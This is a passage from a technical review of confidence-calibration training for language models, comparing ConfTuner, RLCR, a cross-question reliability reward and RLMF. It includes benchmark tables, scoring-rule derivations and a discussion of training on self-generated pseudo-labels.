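The loss is the expected Brier score over the confidence values the model might state. Li and colleagues prove that it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to the true chance that its answer is right. The loss takes the answer as given, so the model can't improve its score by choosing a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues used 2,000 labelled HotpotQA questions and trained for four minutes on four graphics processors. They tested three instruct models on HotpotQA and on four other sets of questions:

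| | HotpotQA ECE: before / after | Average ECE over all five | Average AUROC over all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.480 / 0.041 | 0.277 / 0.108 | 0.592 / 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.631 / 0.421 | 0.378 / 0.287 | 0.616 / 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.677 / 0.103 | 0.439 / 0.188 | 0.522 / 0.681 |

Training on a small labelled set improved all three models' overall level of confidence and how well their confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. The ranking also improved on unfamiliar questions. For example, Llama's AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.503 to 0.701. But Qwen remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it had trained on, so how much the training helps depends heavily on the model.

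The trained model can also rate another model's answers. When the Llama version rated GPT-4o's answers, its average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, and its AUROC was 0.628, compared with 0.595. This means that when training on pseudo-labels, one model can produce the labels and a different one can rate them.

### Comparing confidence across questions

A filter for training data needs the most confident answers to be reliable, which good average calibration does not guarantee. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, measured the largest share of questions a model can answer, most confident first, with an error rate of at most 5%. For RLCR trained on mathematics, this share was only 0.8%, although 73.1% of its answers were right. RLCR mostly stated round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9, which created large groups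 of ties. If more than 5% of the answers in the most confident group are wrong, it may be impossible to accept any answers within that limit.

The method computes the reward for each confidence from a pool of answers to different questions. It sorts the answers by confidence and, for each of several error limits, finds the threshold that accepts the most answers while staying within the limit. Right answers earn a reward if their confidence is above the threshold, and wrong answers earn one if it is below. The reward grows with the distance from the threshold.

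Suppose five answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and only the one at 0.80 is wrong. With no errors allowed, the threshold is 0.90, so the wrong answer is correctly below it and earns a small reward. With 20% errors allowed, the threshold drops to 0.60, so the same answer is above it and receives a penalty. Two other rewards encourage the model to spread its confidence over the whole scale and avoid repeating the same values.

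| Share answered with at most 5% errors | RLCR | Cross-question reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on mathematics, tested on mathematics | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| Trained on mathematics, tested elsewhere | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested elsewhere | 12.3% | 23.6% |

Both parts of the method were necessary for the gain. On mathematics, the share fell from 42.4% to 16.3% without the threshold reward and to 20.1% without the reward for spreading confidence over the scale. Removing the Brier score, which the full reward also includes, made little difference. On Gemma 4 E2B, the share on mathematics rose only from 0% to 0.7%, but at an allowed error rate of 10% it rose from 0% to 37.7%.

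Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that scoring each answer separately pushes confidence towards 0 or 1. This is true for a single outcome, but over many similar answers the Brier score is best when confidence matches their actual accuracy, so the extreme confidence comes from how training turned out, not from the score. Their threshold reward is not a proper scoring rule. For a fixed threshold, its expected value is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the answer is right, so the best confidence is 1 whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. The method is therefore better suited to a quota than to weights that treat confidence as a probability.

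The answers in the pool also have to be recent. A pool of 384 answers from the current model worked best on mathematics. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach used a pool of 5,000 that included answers from earlier versions of the model, the share of questions answered with at most 5% errors fell to zero. This is another sign that confidence drifts quickly during training.

### When the model supplies its own outcomes

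All these methods check answers against a key. Self-training usually has no key, so an obvious substitute is to score confidence against agreement with the model's own majority answer. Let s be the chance that an answer agrees with the majority. The expected Brier penalty is then

s(1 − q)² + (1 − s)q² = (q − s)² + s(1 − s)

The derivation is the same as before with s in place of p, so the best confidence is s, the chance of agreement, regardless of the chance of being right.

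Suppose a model's answers to the question about Australia's capital are 60% Sydney, 30% Canberra and 10% Melbourne, and the majority vote uses a large sample of them. "Sydney" is almost certain to match the majority, so the best confidence in it is close to 100%, and the best confidence in "Canberra" is close to zero. The rule is still proper, but here it rewards an accurate forecast of the vote. When the majority answer is wrong, the rule therefore favors giving it higher confidence than the right answer.

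Using these outcomes in the RLCR reward also changes the model's answers. A model that reports its confidence accurately gets an average reward of s², which is highest when it always gives the majority answer, the same sharpening that majority voting produces.

The missing information is how often the majority is right. The chance that an answer is right is

p = s × (accuracy when it agrees) + (1 − s) × (accuracy when it disagrees)

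A model can estimate s from its own samples, but the two accuracies must come from true outcomes or from an assumption about them. If someone uses human approval as the outcome instead, the confidence that scores best is the chance of approval, for the same reason.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) present RLMF, a method from Yale and Google Research, in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They designed it to train a model to state a confidence for each sentence that matches how consistently its other samples support that sentence. They call this faithful calibration and distinguish it from factual calibration, which compares confidence with the truth.

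The model also predicts what share of its confidence statements will match. For responses that are more faithful than average, the method multiplies the part of the GRPO advantage that comes from faithfulness by 1 + Z, where

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

A response counts up to twice as much if the model judged it accurately. On ten tests, a measure of faithfulness that runs from 0 to 1 rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Without this multiplier, training reached 0.77 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen.

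Greater faithfulness did not always bring confidence closer to the truth. Liu and colleagues also report a Brier score that compares agreement between samples, rather than stated confidence, with correctness. On Llama, the multiplier worsened this score from 0.20 to 0.26, so agreement became a worse guide to correctness even as the model's stated confidence matched it more closely. On Qwen, the score improved from 0.26 to 0.19. Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithful and factual calibration as inherent, so their reward also includes terms for correctness and factual calibration, which require an answer key.

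### What a few labels can add

Suppose a model's samples agree completely on each of 1,000 questions, and 60% of the answers are right. A scoring rule based on agreement trains the model to state 100% confidence. Checking 50 randomly chosen answers would estimate their accuracy at about 60%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points, and checking 200 would halve that error. Such a check is enough to correct the model's overall confidence level on similar questions, much as a fitted temperature would.

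Labels can improve the ranking only if the model has information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If nothing in the question, the reasoning or the model's internal state separates the 600 right answers from the 400 wrong ones, the best confidence under any proper scoring rule is 60% for all of them, and a filter can't use it to tell them apart. The higher AUROCs after ConfTuner suggest that the three instruct models had such information but had not used it when stating their confidence. A small labelled set can therefore set the overall level of confidence and train a model to use information it already has.

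Researchers have mostly tested confidence trained this way by using it at inference time. Damani and colleagues weighted votes by the stated confidence of a model trained with RLCR and got more accurate answers than with a plain majority vote. Li and colleagues used the confidence of a model trained with ConfTuner to choose which answers GPT-4o should revise. With the same number of revisions, this raised accuracy by up to 9.3 points more than using the untrained model's confidence.

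RLMF comes closer to using such confidence to guide training, because the model's judgement of its own response affects how much that response counts. Before reinforcement learning, each model also rated how well its wording matched its confidence on each question, and training used the 1,000 highest-rated and 1,000 lowest-rated questions. On Qwen3-8B, this selection gave a faithfulness of 0.83 and an accuracy of 57%, compared with 0.76 and 23% for randomly chosen questions. The result does not show that confidence trained with a proper scoring rule can safely weight pseudo-labels, because the ratings came from the model before reinforcement learning and the rewards still used an answer key.

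A direct test would train a model's confidence on a small labelled set, use that confidence to weight pseudo-labels on other questions, and compare the result with training on unweighted pseudo-labels. RLCR still has a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, which could matter a lot because a weight of 2c − 1 is very sensitive to inflated confidence.
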